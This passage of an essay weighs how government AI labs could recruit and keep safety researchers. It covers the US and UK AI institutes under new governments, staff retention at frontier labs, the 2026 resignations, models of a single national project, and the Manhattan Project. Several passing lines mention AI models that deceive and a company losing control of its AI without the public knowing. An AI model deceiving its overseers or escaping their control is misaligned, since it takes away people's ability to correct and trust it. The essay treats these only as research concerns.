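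Spenkuch and colleagues studied more than 15,000 officers and about 1.08 million contracts for services and construction. On average, the final cost was 18.6% above the original price. When an officer and the president belonged to different parties, the overrun was larger by about 1% of the original price, or roughly 6% of the average overrun. The increase was 1.8% of the price for contracts of at least $25,000, but there was no clear effect for smaller ones. Long contracts also ran later when the officer and the president were from different parties.

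Lower morale is the most likely explanation. Officers did not get more contracts, or harder ones, when the other party held the White House, and Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that their chances of promotion depended on which party was in power. In a separate survey, federal employees reported working harder and identifying more with their organisation's mission when their own party was in power. The effect was about the same size after Obama replaced Bush as after Trump replaced Obama, so it doesn't seem to be limited to one party's officials or caused by one unpopular president.

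A state lab could easily tolerate a loss of this size, but safety researchers may react more strongly than procurement officers. An officer who arranges building repairs does much the same job under any president, and party membership is a rough guide to whether the officer cares about the job's purpose. A new government that told a safety lab to put speed first would change the purpose of the researchers' daily work. Safety research also depends heavily on judgement, and the effect on procurement was larger where the officer's judgement probably mattered more.

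Safety researchers also have better alternatives than most civil servants. Spenkuch and colleagues found no meaningful rise in departures among civil servants as a whole when the presidency changed hands, although more career senior executives left in the last months of the Obama administration. They suggest that most officials valued a long government career too much to give it up over one president, and that some stayed to influence policy from inside. A researcher with an open offer from a private lab has less to lose by leaving. A change of government might therefore harm a state lab through resignations before it harmed the quality of the lab's work.

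### Two institutes under new governments

The American and British AI institutes are a closer comparison, though neither builds frontier models. Both governments set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023. Both countries have changed government since, and in 2025 the new governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names.

| | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the government since 2023 | Biden, Trump | Sunak, Starmer, Burnham |
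| Current name | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | AI Security Institute |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Research | Has stopped publishing | Still publishes |
| Recent leadership | No permanent director since July 2026 | Its chief technology officer became vice-chair in September 2026 |

In America, the institute's new name came with a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after President Trump took office in 2025. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST, the institute's parent agency, has been acting director since.

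By November the administration had asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. The change might appeal to a safety researcher who wants the president to hear about a dangerous model, but not to one who hoped to warn the public.

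The institute, a testing centre inside the standards agency NIST, had some goodwill to lose. In the 2020 CSET survey, most respondents who rated NIST viewed it favourably, but few of them felt the same about the Department of Homeland Security. A job at the institute was probably one of the easier government jobs to recommend to an AI researcher.

The British institute's aims changed less. The government renamed it in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security, and told it not to work on bias or freedom of speech. Someone who had joined to study discrimination by AI systems had reason to be disappointed. But the institute continued to test frontier models for dangerous abilities and to study how to control them, so most safety researchers' work stayed much the same.

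The institute had also recruited well-known people from private labs before the change. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had led governance work at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Leung stayed in full-time government work for almost three years, through two changes of prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up her full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances and still advises the government. Her career shows that a senior recruit from a frontier lab can stay through a change of government, but the institute would have to publish how many people it has hired from private labs and how long they stayed before anyone could tell how many of her less prominent colleagues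 did the same.

The two histories fit Besley and Ghatak's prediction. Britain changed its leader more often, but each new government kept most of the mission, and safety researchers at the institute could still do and publish the work they had joined for. The new American government changed the mission and then had trouble keeping anyone in charge of it. Firing a director within days may be an example of rematching in their model, in which a new principal looks for someone who shares its aims.

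The comparison can't prove that the mission was responsible, because the two institutes differ in too many other ways. The British institute has far more money, a special pay allowance for researchers and more freedom in hiring. The American one competes for staff with labs headquartered in the same country, and its small budget would have limited it under any president. The Associated Press reports departures from the American institute but doesn't say how many people left or why. Fall's resignation might have had nothing to do with the institute's aims. With the same mission and no more money, the American institute might still have lost many of the same people.

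British researchers can't be sure that their institute will keep its mission either. It is part of a government department, so a future minister could probably stop its publications without a vote in Parliament. A legislature could give researchers more confidence by setting out an institute's aims and right to publish in law and funding the institute several years ahead. A later government could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public, and researchers would have time to look for other jobs.

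## Prestige, colleagues and culture in the existing labs

A state lab with secure funding and aims fixed by law would still compete with employers that many safety researchers like working for. The private labs have the newest models and many of the best people in the field, and a researcher there may be able to influence how a leading company behaves. Some staff still left in public protest in 2026, but none of the best-known people who left announced a move to a government.

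### What the private labs offer besides money

Chandar and Frazier (2026) point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that researchers at frontier labs use models months ahead of anything the public can get. They cite an OpenAI estimate that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day its median researcher works, so that researcher gets about four days of work done in one. At an employer with older models and less computing power, agents might add only one day's work, and the same person would get half as much done. The loss could be smaller, since a day of an agent's work may not be worth a day of a good researcher's. But someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years won't want to spend those years getting less done.

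Access also affects what a researcher can study. Someone inside a lab can look for deception in a model while the company is still deciding how to train it, whereas most outsiders have to wait until its release. Researchers may soon be able to study an unreleased model without being employed by the company that made it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who used to lead a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, credits the company with letting outside evaluators work inside it.

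Joe Carlsmith's career shows how strong the attraction of influence can be. Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and led its research on how dangerous advanced AI might be, before leaving in November 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the old job with great affection, including the time it allowed for thinking and independent writing, so unhappiness there doesn't explain the move. A person who helps to write Claude's principles can affect how it treats millions of users, and a state lab that kept its models secret could not offer that kind of influence.

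Safety staff may also hope to change what their company does. Zarkesh reports that Anthropic has delayed its next big training run and moved a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work. An employee who argued for those decisions has a good reason to stay, although the company might have made them anyway. At Google DeepMind, Turner campaigned against both the Pentagon agreement and cloud sales to Department of Homeland Security agencies, and admits he did not win.

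According to *Akash's Shortform*, a series of notes on an online forum, many people who enter AI safety hope to work for a lab one day, partly because of the prestige, and believe that a reputation for criticising the labs would ruin their chances. If they are right, young researchers might hesitate to join a government team whose job is to look for faults in labs they may later want to work for. The fear may be exaggerated, at least at Anthropic. When one of its researchers resigned in protest in September, two current employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

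Anthropic's mission is probably its greatest advantage with safety researchers. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had a safety team before it had a product, and that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Opinions of its culture now differ. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it relatively strong but still inadequate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Both views could be right, because a company leading the race may be more dangerous than one far behind, even if it is more careful.

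### How colleagues attract colleagues

Good colleagues find mistakes, suggest better experiments and teach skills that nobody has written down. Each strong hire therefore makes a lab more attractive to the next candidate, even if pay and mission stay the same. This makes sorting self-reinforcing and puts a new employer at a disadvantage, largely regardless of its merits.

Suppose ten researchers are considering a new lab. One would join alone, another wants at least one colleague there already, a third wants at least two, and so on up to the last, who wants nine. The first joins, which is enough for the second, and eventually all ten join. Now suppose the second researcher wants two colleagues instead of one. The first still joins, but nobody follows. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and another made up of almost the same people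 does not.

If nine out of ten researchers are only waiting for others to join a government lab first, the government might recruit just one and wrongly conclude that the rest dislike the lab. It could solve the problem by making offers to the first three on the condition that all three accept. Each would then have two colleagues, and the other seven would join one at a time.

Anthropic began with a group of this kind. Former employees told Nolan that seven OpenAI employees left together in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. They never had to persuade anyone to be the only safety researcher at the new company. Well-known later hires may have a similar effect. *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported one such move in June. Jumper is not a safety researcher, but scientists who admire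 his work now have another reason to consider Anthropic.

Labs can also lose people this way, because each departure makes the job less attractive to those who remain. Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up, lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The fourth was Lilian Weng, who had once led safety work at OpenAI. She found that being a co-founder was bad for her health, wanted a more focused job, and reportedly went back to OpenAI. This case doesn't show whether the earlier exits made hers more likely, but it does show that a new lab can't assume its famous founders will stay.

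Like-minded colleagues also affect how people judge their own work. Zarkesh found that biases are hard to notice when the intelligent, well-meaning people around you share them, and realized only after leaving how much those biases had affected his or her own reasoning. The agreement that makes a lab pleasant to work in may therefore keep people there after their reasons for joining have weakened. A state lab whose staff shared a mission would have the same problem, and classification would leave it with fewer outsiders to point out mistakes.

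Growth makes a shared culture harder to keep. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to stay safety-conscious as it expanded to more than 5,000 people. Even if all of the roughly 170 safety staff that Olson counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March had worked at Anthropic, they would be only about 3% of its current workforce. The recent transfers from capability research will have raised that share, but most new colleagues probably still work on something other than safety.

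### Who stays and who moves

Two firms have published figures on how well the labs keep and attract staff. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated how many of the employees who joined between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. Zeki, which tracks where AI specialists work, compared the number of researchers and advanced engineers each lab hired with the number who left. The table combines retention rates from TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* with Zeki's figures, which Fortune (2026) reported in August.

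| Lab | Still there after two years | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic comes first on both measures, but the second, the ratio of hires to departures, reflects growth more than loyalty. If two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 50 a year, but one hires 1,100 people and the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 and 2, although their researchers are equally likely to leave. A state lab would also have a high ratio in its first year, even if its staff were unhappy.

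SignalFire's retention rates don't have this flaw, and they show Google DeepMind almost level with Anthropic. But the rates are old, and cover people who joined before Anthropic had thousands of employees and before its shares made many of them rich. Google DeepMind's position has probably worsened since, because in the second quarter of 2023 it was hiring about 12 people for each one who left.

Engineers who change labs have tended to choose Anthropic. SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. Its analysts expected some of this, since Anthropic was a fashionable new company and Google DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. In Zeki's more recent data, 25% of the people who left Google DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic, 21%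 to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Three rival companies hired 60% of the people who left, and the other 40% includes everyone who joined a start-up, a university or a government, or stopped working. Neither firm separates safety researchers from other staff. The figures fit the idea that Anthropic's mission attracts people, but its rising share value would produce the same pattern. For a state lab, the figures mainly show that a typical researcher who is ready to leave one private lab will have offers from others.

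### The resignations of 2026

The most widely noticed resignation was Jacob Coxon's, from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so he was a capability researcher, not a safety researcher. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such powerful AI.

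Coxon announced that he was leaving the industry altogether, not moving to a government job, although his case sounds like an argument for public control. In November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. He would probably have protested against a government lab opened for that purpose too.

David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he called the company's culture broken. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns,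 Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

Robinson wants AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants, and thinks OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little time for care. Neither report names a new employer. A state lab could address Robinson's complaint more easily than any other made publicly this year, because it would not need to sell anything. But it would still have to resist launch dates set by ministers.

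Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company, including Anthropic, to spend too little on safety. Benton also worried that a company could lose control of its AI without the public ever knowing, and hoped to show at METR that independent checks are possible. Josh Engels, who had studied the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, also moved to METR. A classified state lab would have little to offer someone with Benton's reasons for leaving, because the public would know even less about what happened inside it.

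Zarkesh, who left Anthropic at about the same time as Benton, had joined in October 2024 because the company seemed to select people who cared about the world. The letter warns that believing their company is more likely than its rivals to do good can lead employees to compromise on safety, because they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead when caution would let a rival catch up. Zarkesh cites the fact that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. Staff at a state lab could reason the same way if they believed that only their country could be trusted with the technology.

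### Departures that make no news

None of these five people announced a move to a government, but that is weak evidence about safety researchers in general, because most people who change jobs never explain their decision publicly.

SignalFire's figures allow a rough estimate of how many departures go unnoticed. If 80% of employees remain after two years, about one in ten leaves each year, and if 67% remain, almost one in five does. At those rates, roughly 40 to 70 of the 373 full-time safety staff in Olson's count would leave each year. Safety researchers may be more or less likely to leave than their colleagues, but even a dozen publicised exits would be a small part of the total.

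The researchers whose departures make the news are also unusual. Someone who resigns in protest has a reason to write an essay about it, but people who move to a rival for better pay would rather not discuss it. A researcher who joins a government may have to clear any article with a press office, and may soon need the former employer's cooperation to test its models. Few of the British institute's senior hires from private labs attracted as much attention as Coxon's posts, which reached more than 100 million people overnight. If 50 safety researchers left the labs in a year and five of them quietly joined a government, a newspaper reader could easily think that none had gone into government.

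Publicity also makes disputes over safety seem like the usual reason for leaving, when family, boredom or a better offer may be more common. It leaves out the people who share the protesters' fears but stay. "Not many people leave Anthropic," Zarkesh writes, but we can't tell from resignations whether those who remain are satisfied, hopeful or waiting for their shares to vest.

### The argument over staying

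In October, Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, asked safety-minded employees to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He concedes that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the labs' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their aim of releasing the next model. He also admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

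Defenders of staying usually reply that somebody has to make the most powerful AI safe, and that this is easiest inside the companies that build it. They argue that if everyone who worries about the danger resigns, only people who don't worry will be left to train the models. Benton describes former colleagues who fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but also that they may be contributing to enormous harm if they carry on.

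This disagreement is partly about replaceability and partly about how safety work changes a company's behaviour. For example, if the work makes each release 20% less dangerous but reassures managers enough that they release models 30% more often, the yearly danger rises by 4%. If they release only 10% more often, it falls by 12%. Nobody has measured either effect, so a researcher can reach almost any conclusion by guessing the numbers, and people who enjoy their jobs have an obvious temptation to guess that the increase in releases is small.

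Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is the clearest example of someone who accepts the critics' premises but stays. In response to Coxon's resignation, he said that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He still believes the company is "trying its best". Benton, who used to work for him, vouches for his sincerity and points out that he has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was much money in them.

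Coxon gives a less flattering explanation of why people stay. In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon describes colleagues who have accepted that the race will happen and simply try to make their own work as safe as they can. An outsider would find it hard to tell such a person from someone with a considered plan to influence the company. The difference would matter to a recruiter, since a fatalist might move for a job where safety work seemed likely to succeed.

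Bengio can offer work to researchers who leave. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that it received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. LawZero is among the existing organizations most similar to a state lab, because public money pays for the work and no shareholders profit from it. But its mission is narrower than most governments would choose, and neither government runs it. Bengio also believes that neither the United States nor China is ready to build AI safely, so a researcher who took his advice might turn down a national project as readily as a company.

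Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, has argued for taking senior posts in government and non-profits. Seniority matters because few people in government can tell whether a lab's account of its own safety is convincing. An experienced researcher in a senior post can decide what an institute tests and what ministers hear about the results. A recent graduate would have much less influence there, and might learn more from a few years in a large private team. Irving and Bengio both have organisations to staff, so they have an interest in the advice they give, as do the companies that encourage people to stay.

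Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, give a different reason for keeping away from the labs, though neither is a safety researcher. They have watched friends and colleagues leave universities for AI companies, and worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. If every expert worked for a lab, governments would have no independent experts to consult. A state lab could make this worse by recruiting many of the researchers who would otherwise advise Parliament or Congress from outside, especially if classification then stopped them from speaking publicly.

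### What a new state lab could copy

A government could buy computing power faster than it could acquire almost anything else the private labs have, but it would need far more money than LawZero received. LawZero's funding would cover only about two days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing. Even with enough computing power, a public lab would start without a frontier model of its own. Until it trained one, its safety researchers would have to study weaker models or rely on companies for access, so the first recruits would give up one of the best things about their old jobs.

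The government could also recruit a founding group. The conditional offers described above would work best with a few researchers respected in the field, perhaps from different labs so that the project did not look like a branch of one company. Security clearances would make this harder. If three people agree to join only together, and each has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all three pass is 73%. One denied clearance could end the arrangement after months of waiting. The government would do better to start the group on unclassified work and let members join the secret projects as their clearances arrived.

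A state lab could also easily copy Anthropic's order of hiring. The people who built Anthropic's products joined a company where safety researchers already had some standing. If a state lab hired 1,000 engineers first and added a safety team afterwards, the safety researchers would have to argue with people who had already settled on a schedule. Location matters too, because researchers could keep their homes and friends if the lab were in San Francisco or London rather than a remote desert.

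A good reputation would take much longer. Many researchers disagree about how well Anthropic behaved when safety required sacrifices, but they have evidence to judge it by. A new government lab would have no record, so they would judge it by how the same government had treated its AI institute and the companies that refused its demands. The lab could earn trust only by delaying work on an important model because a test had found something seriously wrong with it, and the delay would not improve its reputation among applicants if it were kept secret.

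Tolerance of dissent may be the hardest thing for a state lab to reproduce. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for the problem he works on, and he still leads the team. At a state lab, the same statement might reveal classified information about the country's progress, and it would embarrass a minister. A safety researcher considering a move from a private lab to a state one could reasonably ask whether its head of alignment would be allowed to make such a statement.

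## One government project instead of many employers

A researcher who doubts that a state lab would tolerate dissent can turn down its offer and stay at a private lab. A consolidated project would remove that choice by replacing private frontier development. Ackerman (2026) supports nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes it and treats such proposals as the latest in a long line of calls to control new technology.

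### When a state lab drains the private ones

A state lab that competes with private labs can make AI more dangerous overall, even if its own work is excellent, because the researchers it hires leave companies that keep building frontier models.

Suppose a frontier lab with no safety staff would cause ten serious accidents a century, and every 50 safety researchers halve that number. Two private labs have 100 safety researchers each. A government then hires 50 from each lab. The table shows expected accidents per century.

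| Arrangement | Private lab A | Private lab B | State lab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state lab | 2.5 | 2.5 | None | 5 |
| The state lab builds frontier models | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| The same, but the private labs find equally good replacements | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| The state only studies private models, and its findings cut their accidents by 60% | 2 | 2 | None | 4 |

When the state lab builds its own models, the total number of accidents rises by 7.5, from 5 to 12.5. Five of the additional accidents come from the private labs' loss of staff and 2.5 from the new lab's models. To bring the total back to 5, the state lab's research would have to cut accidents at all three labs by 60%, which is hard to imagine if the research is secret. A government institute that builds no models would have to cut accidents at the private labs by only half to make up for the staff it takes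 from them.

A government would do less harm by recruiting from the largest safety teams. If a private lab had 200 safety researchers, losing 50 would add about 0.6 expected accidents, raising the total from about 0.6 to 1.25. The same loss at a lab with 100 would add 2.5. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that all researchers are equally useful. In practice, the people most willing to move may be the ones who argued hardest for caution at their old labs.

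### Joining or leaving frontier work

Under the same assumptions, a single project that kept all 200 researchers would have about 0.6 accidents a century on average. It could lose three-quarters of its researchers and still have no more accidents than the two private labs combined. This is a serious argument for consolidation because it holds even if most safety researchers dislike the project.

But it assumes that the merged lab is no more dangerous than either of the old ones. If the combined computing power made its models twice as dangerous, the project would have to keep 100 researchers to match the private labs' record, or 150 if they were four times as dangerous. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also warns that a single American project could prompt China to speed up. With these added risks, the number of people who refuse to join would matter a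 great deal.

A single government project would end sorting between frontier labs. A researcher who trusts Anthropic but not OpenAI would have to join the project or leave frontier work for a university, a non-profit or another profession. People inside the project might still choose their team, but the same leaders would decide every team's purpose.

### What one employer can do to pay

A monopsony can lower pay because its staff have no comparable job to move to. In the Besley and Ghatak model, rival labs gave researchers an outside option of 0.125. Suppose the best job outside the project is worth only 0.03, and success is still worth 0.5 to the state.

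| Researcher | θ | Bonus and effort with rival labs | Bonus and effort with one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.3 | 0.2, effort 0.5 | 0.1, effort 0.4 |
| Mismatched | 0.1 | 0.4, effort 0.5 | 0.2, effort 0.3 |
| Objects to the mission | −0.1 | Not worth hiring | 0.34, effort 0.24 |

The first two researchers lose half their bonuses and work less hard, but the project still gains more from each of them. The state can now profitably offer the objector a bonus of 0.34, because nobody else offers similar work. Consolidation could therefore give a state lab some safety staff who would rather it failed.

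Delfgaauw and Dur (2003), in *From Public Monopsony to Competitive Market*, find another way for a single employer to profit from motivation. In their model, the employer can see how hard people work but not how much they care about the job. When firms compete, workers receive the full value of what they produce and no fixed wage. A single public employer that wants to keep costs down pays less for each unit of effort and adds a fixed wage just large enough to keep the unmotivated workers. Motivated workers put in more effort, so they lose more from the lower rate than they gain from the fixed wage.

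Let µ be the share of all effort that comes from motivation rather than pay. The single employer multiplies the pay for each unit of effort by

√((1 − µ)/(1 + µ))

and divides the number of workers by the same amount. If µ is 0.6, the rate of pay halves, the workforce doubles, and each unit of output costs 20% less. The government saves money, mostly at the expense of the people who care most.

The model assumes that the government wants a fixed amount of output as cheaply as possible. A government racing to build powerful AI would probably care more about output than cost. Safety researchers' pay would be a tiny part of its budget, so saving money is a poor reason to cut their pay. Politicians might cut it anyway because voters dislike high public salaries, and a monopsony would lose fewer people to the cut than a government competing with other employers would.

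Most of the evidence comes from countries that privatised state-owned companies, which is the opposite change. Delfgaauw and Dur cite a study of Mexico, where real wages rose sharply in privatised companies while wages across the country stagnated. The companies said they had raised pay partly to match similar firms. British studies found mixed effects on wages. Privatisation usually changes ownership and competition at the same time, so it is difficult to tell which affected pay.

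### Threats to resign

Staff can also change what an employer does by threatening to leave. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned. The board reinstated him within days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, but employees of a consolidated project would have no such offer.

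Consolidation weakens a researcher's threat to resign because resigning would hurt them more. But it can also make the researcher harder to replace, since the project can't hire someone experienced from a rival. Everyone with similar experience either works there already or has refused to. A researcher whom the project could replace in a month would lose nearly all their bargaining power, but the only person who understood its main test for deception might gain some, especially if earlier share sales had made them rich enough to stop working.

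Researchers could gain more by threatening to leave as a group than individually. If 20 of a project's 25 deception researchers did so, managers would struggle to replace them, particularly if newcomers had to wait for clearances. The government could respond by making it harder to leave. In "The Project", part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects "reduced freedom to leave" for the core team, but doesn't explain whether that means leaving the site, the country or the job.

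Aschenbrenner also expects AI to have automated most lab employees' work by then. If he is right, even a mass resignation might not stop the project. Safety researchers would keep some influence only if the government wanted people, not just other AI systems, to vouch for the safety of its models.

### One mission for everyone

A single project also has to choose a mission for people who disagree. Besley and Ghatak study the same problem in schools. Suppose some teachers and heads want a religious curriculum, others want a secular one, and the government makes every school teach a compromise. Nobody then gains by moving to a school with more like-minded colleagues, because every school teaches the same thing. If schools can choose their own curricula, teachers move to the schools whose curriculum they prefer, and effort rises in every school.

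Suppose two labs are at opposite ends of the earlier mission scale, one publishing all its safety results and the other none. Within each lab, leaders and researchers agree. A success is worth 0.5 to the lab and 0.3 to the researcher. If outside jobs are poor, effort is half the sum of these values, or 0.4.

A government now puts both groups into one project that publishes half its results. The project's mission is half the scale away from the one each person wants, so everyone loses 0.125, as in the earlier example. Success is then worth 0.375 to the leaders and 0.175 to the researchers, and effort falls by 31% to 0.275.

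This fall in effort depends on researchers having poor outside jobs, which consolidation would create. When they have good outside offers, the compromise makes them more expensive to hire instead of reducing their effort. With an outside option of 0.125, each would need a bonus of 0.325 rather than 0.2.

The school result depends on several assumptions. There are equal numbers of employers and workers of each type, all motivated workers have the same outside option, and competition between schools doesn't change that option. Workers differ only in which mission they prefer, not in how strongly they care about any mission. If nearly all safety researchers preferred the same mission, a single project could adopt it and lose very little effort.

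Besley and Ghatak find that when some workers are more committed than others regardless of employer, the most committed workers end up working for the most committed employers. Private labs might then divide into careful and careless ones. A single project would at least prevent that, since careless managers would have to work alongside careful researchers.

Besley and Ghatak admit that their view of competition may be too optimistic, because some missions don't benefit society. This is a bigger problem in AI than in schools. A lab devoted to speed would also get more effort from staff who share its mission, and that extra work could make the world less safe. A compromise mission that slightly reduced the motivation of the most eager capability researchers might therefore be an improvement.

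### When the government absorbs a lab

If the government took over existing labs, most of the project's staff would not have applied to join it. They would stay unless they decided to leave, so the project would keep many people who would never have applied, including some who disagreed with it but had a mortgage or expected the disruption to pass.

Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture or defence contracts rather than outright state ownership. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site. He admits they would lose the comforts of their current jobs, but calls it "our duty" to serve and thinks the social life would resemble San Francisco's. He doesn't discuss how many would refuse.

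In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) worry less about who will want to join than who will pass vetting. They want detailed checks on family and travel, continuous monitoring, and inspection of personal phones and laptops, and they accept that this frustrates researchers and slows research. They also want faster clearances and much wider use of special access for foreigners. If 60% of the 373 full-time safety staff in Olson's count are citizens, about 150 could not hold a clearance without such changes. Harris and Harris recognise that a project must decide what to do with researchers who fail vetting, but they have redacted part of their answer.

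Most of the specialists they interviewed, including people in government, doubted that a department could run such a project day to day. They therefore expect a public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy. An alignment researcher at OpenAI might keep the same manager and desk, and notice the change mainly in the security rules and in who is allowed to see the results.

Under the plan, investors could also receive some of the profits from models that were safe to sell. This would make the project easier to fund, but it would weaken one of the best reasons for safety researchers to prefer a state lab. Investors would still make money from an earlier release, and so would employees if they kept their shares.

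How the government treated unvested shares would affect who stayed. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in unvested shares. If the government pays for them immediately, the researcher can afford to leave. If it pays $500,000 a year for four years, the researcher has a strong reason to stay but not necessarily to work hard.

A merger would also undo researchers' earlier choices of employer. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI over safety, might have to share a laboratory with some of their former colleagues. Researchers with money, strong objections or good university jobs available would be the most likely to leave. Those who stayed would include people who felt a duty to help and people who had no other options.

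Forethought says little about staff, but its main objection to centralisation concerns them indirectly. With several projects, rival companies employ experts who can recognise malpractice and have a reason to expose it. Companies can also compete to look responsible by publishing safety research and examining one another's models. If one project employed everyone with the relevant experience, few outsiders could tell whether its claims were true. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

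### Los Alamos and the man who left

Supporters of a single AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a commission advising Congress recommended a programme on that model in 2024, and that the US energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The original project shows that many scientists will join a secret government laboratory, but its scientists had more choice than the comparison suggests.

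When Robert Oppenheimer began recruiting for Los Alamos, the army planned to make the scientists officers. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and Los Alamos opened in 1943 as a civilian laboratory run by the University of California. Bacher joined on the understanding that he would resign if it became military. Rabi stayed with a radar project in Massachusetts and came only as an adviser. Los Alamos had no private rival, but other wartime laboratories also wanted physicists, which gave the recruits some bargaining power.

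Many of them joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came with the British team, writes in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb, so Rotblat asked to leave.

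Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. Some wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and meant to discuss the bomb's use only after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought that people with such scruples were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

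Security officers produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that much of it was false, and they let him leave the project on condition that he told nobody why. His cover story was worry about his wife in Poland. If a few colleagues had been waiting for someone else to leave first, the secrecy kept them from learning his real reason for leaving.

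Rotblat wrote this account about 40 years later, after a long campaign against nuclear weapons, so he may not remember other people's motives exactly. But it suggests that a project can lose the reason its staff joined and still keep nearly all of them. That might encourage government recruiters, but it should worry researchers who plan to join a state lab and resign if its aims change.

### The hydrogen bomb and a second laboratory

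The dispute over the hydrogen bomb gave American physicists another chance to sort themselves by belief. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Oppenheimer's advisory committee opposed a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Edward Teller, its most determined supporter, decided there were too many obstacles at Los Alamos and left to campaign for a second laboratory, according to NEI Magazine.

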